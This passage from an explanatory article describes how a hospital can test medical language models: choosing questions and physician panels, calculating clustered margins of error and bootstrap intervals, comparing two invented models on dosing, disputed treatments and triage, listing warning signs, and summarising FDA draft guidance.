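| Total | About 31,000 | About 150 |

The first three steps produce a test that the hospital can reuse. Each further model costs about 30,000 calls and 13 clinician hours.

*Choosing questions.* Exam questions are easy to use because they come with answers. But Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that these questions don't represent the work people want models to do. She suggests collecting real exchanges from pilot projects and asking clinicians how they would use the tool. Few researchers have done this. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, which found that 5% used real patient data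 and 1.2% measured calibration.

The hospital in this example uses its own anonymised messages to find 100 settled questions about doses, 50 disputed treatment choices and 50 triage cases. Only half of the triage patients need emergency care, so a model can't do well by sending everyone to hospital.

To separate settled questions from disputed ones, five physicians can first judge all 200, and another fifteen can then judge only those on which the first five disagree. If 80 questions need the second round, this takes 2,200 judgements, or 73 hours, compared with 4,000 judgements, or 133 hours, if all 20 physicians judge every question. However, the first five would still all agree about 7% of the time on a question that splits the profession 55/45, and it would be wrongly classed as settled.

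With only three physicians, that would happen 26% of the time. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three per case to test triage decisions and treated the majority view as correct. Individual physicians matched the majority 90.5% of the time. If each physician's own vote counted towards the majority, which seems likely, the three split 2–1 on about 28% of decisions. Some of those splits were probably real disputes, where marking the minority view wrong would penalise a reasonable answer.

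*Checking rewordings.* About 88% of the rewordings that Alkaeed and colleagues generated passed their checks, so the hospital needs about 910 candidates to end up with 800. A second clinician would add another 27 hours, which is worthwhile because it would show how often the two disagree.

After each answer, the tester asks the model in a separate message how confident it is. Asking in the original message would save 10,000 calls but might change the advice. Agreement among the ten runs gives a second measure of confidence without any extra calls.

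### Why 10,000 answers may be worth only 200

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. If all 10,000 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 1.0 percentage point

But answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. A model that has learned the guidance on apixaban may get all 50 answers to that question right, and a model that hasn't may get all 50 wrong. In the extreme case, 50 answers to a question carry no more information about accuracy than one, and the margin becomes

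1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 6.8 percentage points

Most models fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between the marks for two answers to the same question, the 10,000 answers carry as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 49ρ) independent ones.

| ρ | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 392 | 4.8 points |
| 0.8 | 249 | 6.1 points |
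| 1 | 200 | 6.8 points |

The more consistent a model is, the less its extra answers reveal about its accuracy.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. The simplest remedy is to average the 50 marks for each question and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages:

SE = √(variance of the 200 averages / 200)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If several questions concern the same patient, the tester should group them by patient when calculating the standard error. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared standard errors calculated with and without grouping questions by passage on two reading tests. On one, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without grouping. On the other, it was 1.1 times as large.

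That formula works for averages such as accuracy. AUROC isn't a simple average, so the tester can resample whole questions instead, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 50 answers to each question drawn.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Suppose the test had only four questions, and the model got them right 100%, 100%, 40% and 0% of the time, for an average of 60%. One draw might pick the first question twice and the second and third once each, which gives 85%. Another might pick the last question twice and give a much lower figure. The spread of these results shows how much the score depends on which questions the tester chose. Drawing individual answers from the pool of 10,000 would hide this dependence and bring back the misleading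 1-point margin.

Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages but accepts it for more complicated scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that testers can use for this kind of analysis.

To compare two models, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores on each question, then find the margin of error for the average difference. Models tend to score poorly on the same questions, so this removes some of the noise. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance by a third.

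Extra runs soon add little to a test's ability to detect differences in accuracy. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, 50 runs of a 200-question test would reduce it only to 6.8. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions, even if the answers had no random variation.

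If the hospital cared only about accuracy, it could use its 10,000 calls to run 2,000 questions once in each of the five wordings. With ρ at 0.8, the margin would fall from 6.1 points to 2.0. But the clinicians would have to prepare ten times as many questions, and the tester could no longer separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs. Miller shows that in a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, and rerunning the test can't reduce that variance.

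The margins are wider when each kind of question is scored separately. At 60% accuracy, the margin could be as large as 9.6 points for the 100 dosing questions and 13.6 points for the 50 triage cases.

### Choosing between two models

These are invented results for two models. Model G is more consistent, and Model H is better calibrated.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| All questions: same usual answer in all five wordings | 95% | 75% |
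| Dosing: right answers | 95% | 83% |
| Dosing: average stated confidence | 97% | 84% |
| Dosing: replies that wrongly claim doctors disagree | 1% | 6% |
| Disputed treatments: replies that report the disagreement | 10% | 80% |
| Triage: right decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Triage: average stated confidence | 96% | 81% |
| Triage: emergencies missed | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Triage: needless emergency referrals | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

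For settled dosing questions, the hospital should prefer Model G. A patient who asks once gets a wrong dose 5% of the time from G and 17% of the time from H. Even on cautious assumptions, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. H's confidence is accurate, but an answer marked "84% sure" is little help to a patient who needs the right dose when that dose is in a reference book. A pharmacist should still check G's answers, because G states its wrong doses with great confidence.

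Model H is the better choice for disputed treatments. G usually recommends one option without mentioning that doctors are divided, and because it is consistent, nearly every patient gets the same recommendation. H mentions the disagreement in 80% of its replies and rarely reports disagreement where the answer is settled.

In triage, both models make ten wrong decisions, but G's are far more dangerous because eight of them are missed emergencies, compared with one of H's. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, G's errors add up to 8 × 50 + 2 = 402 and H's to 1 × 50 + 9 = 59. H has the lower total whenever a missed emergency is worse than a needless referral. H's nine needless referrals still matter to a crowded emergency department, so the hospital might try to reduce them before using H.

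A single total would hide these differences. If a leaderboard averaged consistency, dosing accuracy and triage accuracy, G would beat H by 90 to 79, even though G missed a third of the emergencies. Adding the share of replies that report a disagreement to the average would put H first, by about 80 to 70, but a hospital that then chose H would be using the worse model for dosing questions. The hospital should set a minimum standard for each use before it sees the results. It could also use G for doses and H for triage.

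Accuracy and stability also conflict in real triage results. Gourabathina and colleagues tested five models, all now old. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the original cases, at 91.7%, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when a rewrite made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. The researchers also counted missed care and needless care separately, and most of the models recommended needless care more often than the physicians did.

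Some of the rewrites may have changed the case itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o then lost an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewrite, and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but comparing the models with them here is unfair to the models, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority view was stable.

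### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency but many stable errors | The model repeats what it has learned wrongly | Count the settled questions it gets wrong in every wording |
| Good calibration but an AUROC near 0.5 | It states almost the same confidence every time | List the confidence values and count how often each appears |
| High humility score | It hedges or refers in every reply | Add cases that need no hedging, and subtract the hedges there |
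| High accuracy but many missing answers | It skips the hard questions | Recalculate with every missing answer counted as wrong |
| Different results after an update | The company changed the model or the software around it | Rerun the original wordings and compare them question by question |

The check for missing answers comes from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes two skin cameras that use the same diagnostic model. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photographs as poor quality, when many of them are just difficult. The FDA suggests counting every rejected case as wrong. A language model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right is 90% accurate on the questions it answered, but 72% accurate if unanswered questions count as wrong. Abstaining can still be the right choice for a patient, so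 the tester should publish both figures.

Updates need a separate check because gains and losses can cancel out, leaving average accuracy unchanged while some patients get worse advice. Rerunning the 200 original wordings ten times each takes 2,000 calls and shows which answers changed. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, document searches and safety filters among the parts that can change a device's behaviour. The tester should rerun the check after a change to the model or any of these parts, and also on a regular schedule in case a supplier makes a change without announcing it.

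### What the FDA asks for

In its January 2025 draft guidance, which is not binding, the FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". Repeatability has its usual meaning, and reproducibility means agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. The FDA adds that not every diagnostic device needs such a study, though some types have their own rules.

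The FDA wrote these definitions mainly for devices that take physical measurements, where the changed condition might be a different operator. Shyr and colleagues adapted them to language models by treating different prompts as the changed conditions. Fair rewordings would fit the definition just as well.

Other parts of the FDA's draft also match the steps above. Under the draft, manufacturers should give confidence intervals and account for repeated observations of the same patient, by resampling or with formulas for clustered data. They should also describe how uncertain the answer key is and, if clinicians supplied it, how much their answers varied. For devices that output a risk score, the FDA mentions calibration plots and the ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated, as possible methods.

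The FDA also suggests that repeatability studies can help it understand how uncertain a device's outputs are. These studies detect uncertainty only when it makes the outputs vary. A device that repeats the same error would pass, and the FDA acknowledges that such a study doesn't measure the patient's true condition. A manufacturer would need to test calibration as well.

In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI, proposing a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify (FDA, 2026). A device would go through benchmark tests, then a check in clinical conditions. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the tests might examine whether a device recognises urgent situations, explains uncertainty and performs consistently. Mondaq reports that the FDA is also asking whether "talk to your doctor" makes advice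 to patients any less directive. If the FDA decides the phrase makes no difference, companies would have less reason to put it in every reply.

The discussion paper sets no requirements, but the official leading the work has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments.

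One idea under discussion is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Some faults would then first appear in use, so hospitals would have more reason to keep their own test questions and rerun them.
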